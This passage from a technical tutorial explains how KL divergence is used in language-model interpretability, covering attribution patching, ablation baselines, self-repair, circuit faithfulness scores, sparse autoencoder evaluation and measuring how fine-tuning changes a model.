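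### The zero-gradient problem

Testing 32,000 edges separately takes a long time, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, a method called attribution patching. If a is a component's activation, a′ its replacement and L the metric, the estimate is

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇L(a)

One backward pass gives the gradients for every component. This works for the logit difference, but it fails for the KL divergence if the gradient comes from the unmodified run. The derivative of KL(p||q) with respect to the logit of token v is

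q(v) − p(v)

In the unmodified run, q equals p, so the derivative is zero for every token. By the chain rule, the gradient is then zero for every activation in the model. The method therefore gives every component, essential or irrelevant, a score of zero, apart from numerical error.

Integrated gradients avoid the problem by using gradients from several points between the original and the replacement. The total change is the integral of the slope along the path:

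L(a′) − L(a) = ∫ (a′ − a) · ∇L(a + t(a′ − a)) dt, with t from 0 to 1

The toy model's ablation produced a KL divergence of 0.085 nats. When the logit changes are introduced gradually, the slope of the divergence is 0 at the start, 0.083 halfway and 0.177 at the end. The ordinary method uses the slope at the start, so it would estimate an effect of zero. The halfway slope alone gives nearly the right answer, because the divergence is approximately quadratic and its slope rises at a nearly constant rate.

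Michael Hanna and colleagues published a version for circuit edges in 2024. It moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other and scores all the edges together using the average gradients along the way. This takes only a few backward passes, but each edge's score is still an approximation, because replacing that edge alone would follow a different path. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses this method to choose 3,000 candidate edges before a slower search. Taking the gradient from the corrupted run also avoids the problem of a zero gradient, because q differs from p there.

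### What should replace the component?

The measured importance of a component depends heavily on what replaces its output. Suppose the component in the toy model writes (6, 0) on every prompt. Replacing this output with zero, called zero ablation, gives a divergence of 0.085 nats. Replacing it with its average, or with the component's output on another prompt, gives a divergence of zero because the replacement is identical to the original. Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on the output at all, while the other replacements test whether it depends on the part that varies between prompts.

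Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or give its later layers contradictory inputs. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to "Mary" and 1% to "Alice". Losing the information that distinguishes them might produce an even split, a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the original distribution. Inserting an activation from a prompt about Alice might instead reverse the probabilities, which gives 4.5 nats, most of it due to the false information.

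To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task's prompts. They find it by starting from the mean activation and adjusting it by gradient descent. In theory, this optimal ablation never does more damage on average than zero, mean or resample ablation. Zero and the mean are both constants, and resampling does the average damage of many constants, which cannot be less than the damage done by the best one.

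The methods were compared on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's activation with the one from a matching prompt with different names, as ACDC does.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this method's effect (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
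| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Activation from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Activation from a matching prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a component at each of these medians, an effect of 0.10 with optimal ablation corresponds to about 0.11 with a matching prompt, 0.30 with the mean, 0.56 with a random prompt and 0.90 with zero. Two published importance values could therefore differ ninefold only because the replacements differed. The rankings of components also differ, most of all for zero ablation.

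The choice of replacement activations also affects circuit searches. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits separately with each ablation method and measured each circuit's KL divergence from the full model. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit found with optimal ablation had a divergence 32% lower than the best found with matching prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random prompts. Conmy and colleagues found that when ACDC used zeros instead of corrupted activations, its AUC for IOI fell from 0.869 to 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

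Li and Janson also found that ACDC's search misses better circuits. With matching prompts, their search method found an IOI circuit with 385 edges and a divergence of 0.220 nats. This circuit had 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence.

Optimal ablation can miss a component's importance if the component contributes the same thing on every prompt in the task, because the constants are trained on that task and can supply the same contribution. In IOI, for example, the next word is always a name, so a constant could replace the effect of a component that makes names more likely. The component would then look unimportant, even if the model needs it on ordinary text. A low divergence therefore shows that the component contributes little that varies within the task. Mean ablation has the same limitation if the average comes only from the task's prompts.

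### Self-repair

A component can also look unimportant because later components make up for its loss. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, removing a name mover head causes "backup" heads to start copying the correct name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which later components restored about 70% of the lost effect, but argue that the remaining 30% is usually large enough to see.

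The divergence can make that remainder much harder to see. Suppose a model chooses between "Mary" and "John" with a logit difference of 2, all of which comes from a single head. Without self-repair, removing the head reduces the difference to 0 and gives a divergence of 0.328 nats. If backup heads restore 70% of the difference, it falls only to 1.4 and the divergence is 0.022 nats. The fall in the logit difference is still 30% of the head's contribution, but the divergence is only 7% of its value without repair, roughly as the quadratic approximation predicts.

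A small divergence after ablating a single head does not show whether that head normally contributes to the behaviour, because a backup head may have compensated. Removing the head and its suspected backup together can help to settle this. If the resulting divergence is much larger than the sum of the divergences from removing each alone, the two may be substitutes. However, two independent heads that each lower the same logit difference by the same small amount will together produce about four times the divergence of one, which is twice the sum. The change in logit difference is a better check because it would only double in this case. Researchers can also hold later components at their original activations, which prevents backup heads from responding, and measure the head's direct effect on the output.

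### Normalised faithfulness

Khadka scores a circuit by comparing its divergence with that of full ablation:

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

A circuit's score is 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL is the circuit's divergence from the full model at the answer position and KL_cut is the divergence when every edge is cut. A perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. If KL_cut is 2 nats, a circuit with a divergence of 0.1 nats scores 0.95. If KL_cut is 0.5 nats, the same divergence gives a score of only 0.80. The score is negative if the circuit diverges more from the full model than the empty circuit does.

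MechRL uses this score to train a single policy that removes edges from GPT-2 Small. The reward favours small circuits and heavily penalises any that fall below a target score. Khadka trained the policy on twelve variants of IOI, greater-than and docstring, then applied it without further training to seven other behaviours. For predicting a gendered pronoun, the policy kept 628 edges and scored 0.997. For a simple syllogism, it kept 1,175 edges and scored 0.826. After brief extra training, it kept 290 edges and scored 0.920 on the syllogism. Khadka acknowledges that a separate search for each behaviour finds smaller circuits and is more efficient.

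A circuit with a score of 0.90 can still be missing about 32% of the logit change, so the score does not mean that the circuit reproduces 90% of the computation. Under the quadratic approximation, the remaining divergence is proportional to the square of the missing logit change. A circuit that recovers half of every logit change therefore leaves about a quarter of the total divergence and scores about 0.75.

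The score also depends on the corrupted prompt. When every edge carries its corrupted activation, the model gives the output for the corrupted prompt, so KL_cut is the divergence between the outputs for the two prompts. A corrupted prompt that changes the output more raises KL_cut, and a circuit with the same remaining divergence then gets a higher score. So scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same corruption.

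In MechRL, keeping all 3,000 candidate edges still gives a score below 1 (0.85 to 0.92 for the docstring variants). Khadka sets each behaviour's target slightly below this ceiling. The scores may fall short of 1 partly because the preselection usually ranks edges by a task score, while the final score uses the KL divergence, so edges that affect parts of the output the task score does not measure can be lost before the search begins.

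Khadka also checked the circuits without relying on f. Removing a circuit from the full model almost eliminated the behaviour, as measured by the behaviour's own task score. For the six new behaviours with published circuits, the policy's circuits contained most or all of the heads named in earlier research. Random sets with the same number of edges failed, but this is a weak test because a random set is unlikely to contain a complete path from the input to the output.

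### When the top tokens change but the divergence is almost zero

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, used patching to study how Llama-3.3-70B represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. They had the model write 28 conversations between characters at four levels of expertise, without stating the characters' credentials. A simple classifier predicted the partner's level best from layer 8, with 79% accuracy. But adding the activation difference between two levels of expertise at that layer hardly changed the classifier's prediction at the last layer. Adding the difference at layer 36 produced 86% of the full change.

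The reported measure of change in the model's output is how many of the five most probable next tokens were replaced. Patches in late layers replaced about one in three, an overlap of about 0.67, while patches at layer 8 replaced almost none. An overlap of 0.67 can occur even when the KL divergence is near 10⁻⁸ nats, although it appears to be a substantial change.

By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 10⁻⁸ nats means that no token's probability changed by more than about 0.00007. If the top five tokens all had substantial probabilities, other tokens could replace them only if they were almost exactly tied. The top five can change much more easily when the model is nearly certain of one token. Suppose this token has a probability of 0.999999, and a patch multiplies the probabilities of half the remaining tokens by 1.2 and divides the others by 1.2. The divergence is only about 2 × 10⁻⁸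 nats, but the tokens in second to fifth place, which the model would almost never produce, can easily change.

A calculation error could produce the same combination. By default, PyTorch's KL function divides the sum by the number of vocabulary entries. Llama 3.3 has 128,256 entries, so a true divergence of 0.0013 nats would appear as 10⁻⁸. At that true divergence, individual probabilities can change by up to 0.025, which leaves much more room for changes in the top five. Rounding could also reorder tokens with nearly equal logits, but it would probably have affected the patches at layer 8 too.

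These explanations are easy to distinguish. The top token's probability shows whether the model was nearly certain, and summing the divergence directly over the whole vocabulary, in 64-bit precision, shows whether the software has divided it. If the divergence really is that small, the patch has almost no effect on which token the model would produce at that position, however much it changes the top five.

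## How well does a reconstruction of activations preserve the output?

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector using a few learned features. To test how well this reconstruction preserves the model's output, researchers substitute it for the original activation, usually at every position in a text, and run the remaining layers as normal. They then calculate KL(p||q). A divergence of zero would mean that the reconstruction kept everything that affects the next-token distribution.

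An autoencoder's encoder turns the activation into a strength for each feature, and most of these strengths are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, but the dictionary (the full set of features) often has tens of thousands of entries. Standard training minimises the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction while keeping the number of active features low, but it does not use the model's predictions.

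### Why squared error is not enough

Two reconstructions with the same squared error can affect the output differently. The last hidden state in the toy model is (7, 1), and the reconstructions (8.4, 1.2) and (6.8, 2.4) both have a squared error of 2. The first is the original vector scaled by 1.2, and RMSNorm removes that scaling, so the divergence is zero. The second points in a different direction and produces a divergence of about 0.005 nats.

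Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that training on squared error can waste much of the dictionary on features with little effect on the output. As dictionaries grow, autoencoders also tend to split one feature into several more specific ones. In the extreme case, a dictionary could hold a separate feature for every activation in the dataset, which would give perfect reconstructions but explain nothing. Neither squared error nor KL divergence would detect this problem, because both are zero for a perfect reconstruction.

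Among autoencoders of the same kind, squared error can still predict the KL divergence. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied GPT-2 Small and a series of models that included GPT-4. They used TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features and set the others to zero. When k was fixed and only the dictionary size changed, the KL divergence and the cross-entropy increase both followed a power law in the squared error, so each halving of the squared error reduced the divergence by the same factor.

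The relationship between squared error and the increase in cross-entropy did not hold when k was changed after training, and it also depended on the type of autoencoder. In GPT-2 Small, TopK autoencoders increased cross-entropy less than other types with the same squared error. Comparisons between training methods therefore need to measure the effect on the output directly.

### The problem with "loss recovered"

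Many studies report how much of the model's loss a reconstruction recovers:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_orig)

L_orig is the model's ordinary cross-entropy loss, L_SAE is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace that activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0. The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, with 16 million features, scored 0.982.

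This score makes the autoencoder look better than it is because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much. If the stream is zero at every position, the later layers receive the same input at each one, and the model makes the same prediction whatever the text. Suppose the ordinary cross-entropy loss is 2 nats and zero ablation raises it to 12. An autoencoder that scores 98.2% then raises the loss by 0.18 nats, and one that raised it by a full nat would still score 90%.

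Gao and colleagues proposed measuring a reconstruction's quality by how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same loss. With their autoencoder's reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Such a large drop in equivalent compute can correspond to a small increase in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. For instance, if loss were proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12% higher.

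The compute comparison requires data on how loss falls with compute in similar models. It also doesn't show that the altered GPT-4 makes the same predictions as a smaller model.

Loss recovered can reach 100% while the predictions still differ. Jin, Wang and colleagues (*C2R*, 2026) trained five types of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For four of the five, loss recovered was at least 100%, so the loss with the reconstruction was no higher than the model's ordinary loss. They also calculated a KL score, 1 − KL/KL_zero, which works like the normalised circuit score but uses zero ablation as its baseline. These scores were only about 0.96.

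If zero ablation produced a divergence of 10 nats, the missing 4% would be 0.4 nats per token, close to the figure for 2-bit quantization of Llama 3 8B. Increases and decreases in loss on individual tokens can cancel in the average. Jin and colleagues put the changed model first in the divergence, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores that put the original model first.

### Are the errors worse than random ones?

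In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 Small with their autoencoder reconstructions and, separately, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions caused about two to four and a half times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. This was puzzling because a good autoencoder should mostly leave out details that have little effect on the output.

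The random points may have been too weak a comparison. A uniformly random direction spreads its length over all 768 dimensions, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If the model is most sensitive to the directions along which its activations vary most, a uniformly random change will have little effect.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment on about 2 million tokens with two more realistic baselines. One moves the activation along the difference between two activations from elsewhere in the data. The other uses the difference between two artificial activations, drawn at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Earlier work moved the original activation towards another one, which partly subtracts the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions containing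 this subtraction caused more divergence than those without it.

Gurnee's result held again for uniformly random directions, but the realistic baselines generally caused an average divergence much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the gap almost disappeared for autoencoders with various numbers of active features. The remaining gap varied considerably between layers, so no single figure describes how much of Gurnee's effect remained with the realistic baselines.

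These results make the errors less puzzling. But at layer 6, a reconstruction still changes the output about as much as a random change of the same size with realistic statistics. An autoencoder that left out only unimportant details would change the output less.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error vector. Larger and smaller autoencoders mostly have high error in the same contexts, so a larger dictionary may reduce the errors without changing where they are worst.

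*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* also provides evidence that a list of active features does not fully describe an activation. Real GPT-2 activations tolerated small changes, but those assembled from autoencoder features did not, even when they matched some statistical and geometric properties of real ones.

### Training on the divergence itself

Braun and colleagues trained autoencoders to preserve the language model's output. They replaced the squared error with the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the reconstruction, and kept the penalty on active features. The model's weights stay fixed, and the gradient passes back through its later layers to the autoencoder. The gradient of the divergence is zero only when the outputs already match, so the zero-gradient problem of attribution patching does not prevent training.

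End-to-end training was tested mainly at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. With the same number of active features, its cross-entropy increase was less than 45% of that from standard training. The table compares three autoencoders with similar cross-entropy increases.

| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use across the dataset | Cross-entropy increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
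| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence plus squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training. Giving the standard autoencoder twice as much data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably improve it, so extra compute alone does not explain the difference.

Karvonen found that a short final stage of training can achieve much the same result. The autoencoder first trains on squared error alone, then on both squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. The two terms can differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000, so Karvonen rescaled the divergence in each batch to match the size of the squared error.

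This stage reduced the cross-entropy increase by 20% to 50%. In Gemma-2-2B, it matched or outperformed full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features and took about half as long. With 20, it did worse, apparently because training had not finished.

Much of the error seems to have a simple cause. Fine-tuning limited to a rank-2 change in each of the autoencoder's weight matrices, which allows only two independent directions of change, still gave more than half of the full benefit. Adding a small linear map or MLP after the autoencoder gave about 60% of it, but combining either with fine-tuning improved little on fine-tuning alone. A large fall in divergence can therefore come from a small correction rather than better features.

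### The same output by a different route

A reconstruction could preserve the output without preserving the computation that normally produces it. Suppose attention heads X and Y in a later layer can both make "Mary" more likely, but only X does so on ordinary inputs. An autoencoder trained to minimize the KL divergence could drop the feature that X uses and add one that activates Y. The divergence would be small, but a researcher who studied the model with the reconstruction in place would identify the wrong head.

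Braun and colleagues found signs that something like this can happen. Training on the KL divergence alone gave much larger squared errors at every later layer than standard training, even though the cross-entropy increases were almost equal. The learned features were also not robust across random seeds. To keep the later computation closer to the original, the researchers added another term:

loss = KL divergence + penalty on active features + β · squared error at later layers

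The number β controls the strength of the added term. Adding this term made the errors in the later layers very similar to those from standard training, and the autoencoder kept most of the efficiency gained from training on the divergence.

This is good evidence that the activations take a more similar path, but not proof that every computation is the same. Squared error has the same weakness at a later layer as at the layer being reconstructed. Braun and colleagues also note that the added term may encourage the autoencoder to learn features that matter less to the output.

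Karvonen kept the squared error at the autoencoder's own layer in the training objective for a similar reason. Fine-tuning on the KL divergence alone gave almost the same validation loss as fine-tuning on both, but a much larger squared error, so the loss on the output barely reflected how far the activations had moved.

### Does a lower divergence mean better features?

To test whether training features on the KL divergence gives them a stronger effect on the output, Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2's activations along the directions of individual features. At layer 6, features trained on the KL divergence alone had the least effect of the three kinds that Braun and colleagues had compared. Features trained with the additional later-layer loss had no stronger effect than standard ones.

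Lee and Heimersheim suspect that training on the KL divergence makes features point more evenly in all directions, including those the model is less sensitive to. They acknowledge that comparing autoencoders with similar numbers of active features may be unfair, because end-to-end training preserves the output better for the same number of active features. They also used features that were not active in the text, so the test doesn't show how much each feature matters in the contexts where it normally appears.

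In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 200 autoencoders of seven types with eight measures. One measure tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, and another tests whether a language model can use a short description of a feature to predict when it will activate. Others test whether editing a few features changes one piece of information without affecting related ones. The benchmark uses loss recovered to measure how well a reconstruction preserves the output.

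The autoencoders that recovered the most loss were not reliably the best on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn a nested series of dictionaries, recovered less loss than two TopK types but performed best on five of the eight measures in Gemma-2-2B, especially with 40 to 200 active features. Larger dictionaries generally recovered more loss, but for most types of autoencoder they made individual concepts harder to isolate. Some of these patterns may depend on the model, because Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

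Jin and colleagues measured the KL divergence, which allows a more direct comparison. They were trying to reduce feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. For example, a feature for words that start with S might fail to activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. Their method, C²R, discourages features with similar directions from sharing the same concept. The table gives averages over five training runs on Gemma-2-2B with 100 active features.

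| Autoencoder | KL score | Interpretability score | Absorption (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.962 | 0.931 | 0.191 |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.931 | 0.036 |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.930 | 0.082 |
| C²R | 0.963 | 0.931 | 0.066 |

The KL scores are almost identical, but Batch TopK has more than five times as much absorption as Matryoshka. The interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from its description, does not reveal this difference either.

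In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues removed one part of C²R, and the KL score fell from 0.963 to 0.844. The interpretability score rose from 0.924 to 0.987, the highest in that comparison, which means the descriptions of the features became more predictive. But the features also overlapped much more, making the dictionary more redundant.

Comparing the same autoencoders before and after fine-tuning gives equally mixed results. Karvonen tested ReLU autoencoders, which set negative feature strengths to zero but do not fix the number of active features. Fine-tuning made them better at identifying concepts with single features and at changing one fact while leaving related facts alone, but worse at removing spurious correlations. TopK autoencoders changed less, and not always in the same direction. Autoencoders trained end to end from the start did notably worse than standard ones on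 several measures, despite similar cross-entropy losses.

This may be partly because computing the KL divergence requires running the model on whole texts, so each training batch contains many closely related activations. Standard training can avoid this by shuffling activations from many texts. Larger batches made little difference in Karvonen's fine-tuning experiment, but related activations could still matter in full end-to-end training. Karvonen also suggests that the benchmark may favour neatly separated features even if the model's own representations are more entangled.

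Good reconstruction and high interpretability scores, even together, do not show that an autoencoder has learned the model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with key components fixed at random values reconstructed activations well and had interpretability scores comparable to those of fully trained ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares autoencoders trained on different amounts of data, likewise concludes that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

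A lower divergence may be most useful when researchers build circuits out of autoencoder features. They usually have to include an "error node" for whatever the reconstruction misses, and Karvonen notes that this node is often among the most important contributors to the result. Reducing the divergence should leave less of the behaviour unexplained, although Karvonen did not test this on circuits. A low divergence matters even more when interpretable components replace every MLP layer. Karvonen cites a 2025 attempt in which such replacement models matched the original model's output in only about half of cases, even for relatively simple behaviours.

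## How much has fine-tuning changed a model?

Fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model, and a shift in probabilities that hardly matters at one token may build up to a large effect over a thousand. Measuring the change therefore requires a divergence for whole responses as well as the per-token divergence.

### From one token to a whole response

The probability that a model writes a response y is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn, including a final token that marks the end. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so for a base model p and a fine-tuned model q

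log( p(y) / q(y) ) = Σ log( p(yₜ | prefix) / q(yₜ | prefix) )

where the prefix is the prompt plus all the response tokens before position t. The sequence-level divergence is the average of this sum over responses sampled from p. At any one position with a fixed prefix, the next token follows p's next-token distribution, so the average of the log-ratio there is the ordinary KL divergence. Averaging over prefixes as well gives the chain rule:

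KL(p||q) over responses = Σ E[ KL( p(·|prefix) || q(·|prefix) ) ], with prefixes sampled from p

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives this for texts of a fixed length. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses a version for responses of any length.

If the expected divergence is 0.01 nats per token, it adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. A response of that length from the base model is then typically about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under the base model as under the fine-tuned one. Someone who could calculate both probabilities could usually tell which model wrote it, even if the two models' responses looked alike to a reader.

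An average over a fixed text uses the same per-token divergences but takes the prefixes from that text. Suppose a base model begins its answer to a prompt with a refusal 1% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 50% of the time. After a refusal, the base model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two possible next tokens, while the fine-tuned model assigns them 0.99 and 0.01. After any other beginning, the models give identical next-token distributions from then on.

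With the base model as the reference, the divergence at the second token after a refusal is 1.61 nats. But the base model rarely refuses, so the second token adds only 0.016 nats to the sequence-level divergence. With the fine-tuned model as the reference, the second token adds 0.32 nats, because that model refuses half the time. On a fixed text without refusals, the divergence at the second token would be zero. A study of fine-tuning should therefore report the direction of the divergence and which model or dataset supplied the prefixes.

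### Estimating the divergence from samples

The sequence-level divergence is an average over every possible response. There are too many responses to list, so researchers estimate the divergence from a sample. They do this often, mainly because reinforcement learning from human feedback usually subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. Training software therefore routinely calculates and logs the estimate.

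The plain estimator samples responses from the first distribution and averages log(p(y)/q(y)). It is unbiased, which means that it is correct on average, but it varies a lot and can be negative. In 2020 John Schulman popularised a form that adds a correction to each sample:

log( p(y) / q(y) ) + q(y) / p(y) − 1

The correction, q/p − 1, averages zero under p, so in theory it adds no bias. It also tends to be high when the log-ratio, log(p/q), is low, which cancels some of the variation. Their sum is never negative, because log(q/p) is at most q/p − 1. Schulman also described a simpler form, half the squared log-ratio, which is slightly biased.

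Amini and colleagues propose a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, named after a theorem about replacing a random quantity with its average given part of the sample. It calculates the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response and sums the results, so only the prefixes are random. They prove that it is unbiased and never has a higher variance than the plain estimator. It needs little extra computation, since the models have to produce the full next-token distributions anyway.

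In a small example, the toy models each write two tokens. The first token follows p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in one model and q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the other. If the first token is A, the second follows the same two distributions. If the first token is B or C, both models have the same distribution for the second. By the chain rule, the true divergence is 0.085 + 0.7 × 0.085, or 0.145 nats. The table shows how each estimator performs with a single sampled response.

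| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | 0.145 | 0.540 |
| Half the squared log-ratio | 0.156 | 0.090 |
| Log-ratio with Schulman's correction | 0.145 | 0.084 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 0.145 | 0.039 |

The toy example makes Schulman's correction look better than it is, because no response in it is more than twice as likely under q as under p. Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They sampled 4,000 responses from it for each of 512 prompts and estimated its KL divergence from the original model. With one response per estimate, the plain estimator gave 6.76 ± 0.16, the Rao–Blackwellised one gave 6.76 ± 0.11, and the one with Schulman's correction gave 6.28 ± 2.54.

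Rare negative reviews caused the large spread, because they were much more likely under the original model and made the correction very large. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability. A limited sample can also produce a low average, because the correction averages zero only if the sample includes these rare reviews in the right proportion. Scaling the correction by its best multiple instead of 1 removed the problem, but the estimator was then no better than the plain one.

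### Models with different vocabularies

The chain rule applies only if both models divide text into the same tokens. If one model encodes "unhappy" as a single token and another splits it into "un" and "happy", their next-token distributions cover different sets of outcomes, and the first model has no matching position after "un". Fine-tuning usually leaves the vocabulary unchanged, but the problem arises when researchers compare the effect of fine-tuning with the differences between unrelated models.

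Both models do assign a probability to the whole text, however they divide it. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* uses this to place more than a thousand models in one space. Each model gets a vector with its log-probability for every text in a fixed collection. The method subtracts each model's average over the texts, then each text's average over the models. The squared distance between two vectors, divided by the number of texts, is approximately twice the KL divergence. Equivalently,

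KL ≈ ½ Var( log p(x) − log q(x) )

over the texts x. This is the half-variance formula for small logit changes again, with whole texts in place of tokens. If the differences on three texts are 2, 0 and −2 nats, the estimate is about 1.33 nats per text.

The formula would be exact if the log-ratio followed a normal distribution over texts sampled from p. In practice the texts come from neither model, so the estimate can miss some changes. If fine-tuning made every text in the collection less likely by the same factor, the variance and the estimate would both be zero, even though the lost probability must have gone to other texts. The formula could therefore underestimate the difference between a chat model and its base model if fine-tuning had made web text in general less likely.

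Kishino and colleagues compared 66 pairs of models and found that fine-tuning had a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte. They measured this on texts from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. They estimated the entropy of these texts at about 0.71 bits per byte, so a divergence of 0.40 is substantial. Other random samples from the Pile gave very similar estimates, but they did not test other kinds of text, such as conversations.

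*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, a 2026 follow-up, addresses part of this gap by using the log-probability of a response given its prompt and averaging the divergence over a shared set of prompts. This suits chat models better because their training mainly concerns responses.

Kishino and colleagues also used the logit lens to read predictions from each layer of 50 models, treating each layer as a separate model. Adjacent layers differed by a median of 3.0 bits per byte, more than the 2.2 between randomly chosen models of any type. Kishino and colleagues warn that readings from early layers are noisy, so the 3.0 figure partly measures how badly the logit lens fits those layers, and it doesn't show that one layer changes the model's knowledge more than fine-tuning does.

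Between steps 120,000 and 130,000 of training, the squared distance the Pythia models' weights had moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The KL divergence grew much more slowly, as a power of the number of steps with an exponent between 0.15 and 0.33, depending on the model's size. At an exponent of 0.2, doubling the number of steps increases the divergence by only about 15%. Many different sets of weights produce the same predictions, so the distance between two models' weights is a poor measure of how much their predictions differ.

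### Where do base and chat models differ?

An average over a response can hide where the change occurs. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that the divergence between safety-trained models and their counterparts without safety training was concentrated in the first few tokens of the response. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. On ordinary chat requests, the divergence between the base and chat models was more than three times as high near the start of the response as it was on average over the full response.

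A low divergence later in the response doesn't mean that the base model would have written the same thing, because each comparison gives both models the same preceding tokens. Suppose the chat model starts to refuse with probability 0.99 and the base model with probability 0.01. With the chat model as the reference, the divergence at the first token is 4.5 nats. If both models continue a refusal in the same way once it has started, the divergence at every later position is zero.

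*SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that trains reasoning models to work through safety questions before they answer. The trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and very low on general prompts. This supports the paper's claim that the training changed more than the opening words. It is weaker evidence that the model is safer, because a sustained change in reasoning style would produce the same result. Measurements at later positions also include only responses long enough to reach them.

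Minder and colleagues looked for the learned features that account for the difference between a base model and its chat model. They used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one shared dictionary of features from the activations of both models. Each feature has two directions, one for reconstructing the base model's activation and one for the chat model's. If the base direction has a length near zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

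The standard crosscoder can make a concept look new in the fine-tuned model when the base model already represents it. Its penalty on the length of the directions can shrink the base model's direction to zero. It can also describe one concept with different features in the two models. Minder and colleagues compared this version with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch and has no such penalty.

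They used the KL divergence to test whether the apparently chat-specific features mattered:

1. Run the base model on a chat and take its activation at layer 13.
2. Add the chat model's version of a chosen set of features.
3. Put the result into the chat model at the same layer and run the remaining layers.
4. Calculate the divergence between this hybrid's predictions and those of the real chat model.

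The more a set of features lowers the divergence, the more of the difference between the models it accounts for. The test used 512 conversations. The table shows how much of the divergence each change removed, compared with inserting the unaltered base activation. "Start of response" means the second to tenth tokens.

| What the hybrid received | Full response | Start of response |
|---|---|---|
| The chat version of every feature | 59% | 78% |
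| BatchTopK: the more chat-specific half of 3,176 features | not given here | 50% |
| BatchTopK: the less chat-specific half | not given here | 6% |

The comparison between the two halves covers only the start of the response, where most of the difference lies. It shows that ranking by direction length works for BatchTopK. The same ranking failed with the standard crosscoder, where the features that looked most specific to the chat model did no better than the rest.

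The features explain only part of the change. Over full responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct removed slightly more of the divergence than all the features did. The percentages also overstate how complete the explanation is, as circuit scores do, because removing 78% of the divergence still leaves about 47% of the logit difference.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Inserting the chat model's activations only at these tokens worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the features. So much of the difference at this layer seems to be at a few token positions. Minder and colleagues studied mainly the middle layers of small models, and they could not tell whether a feature was new or an old one that had started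 to respond to different text.

### Does the divergence predict forgetting?

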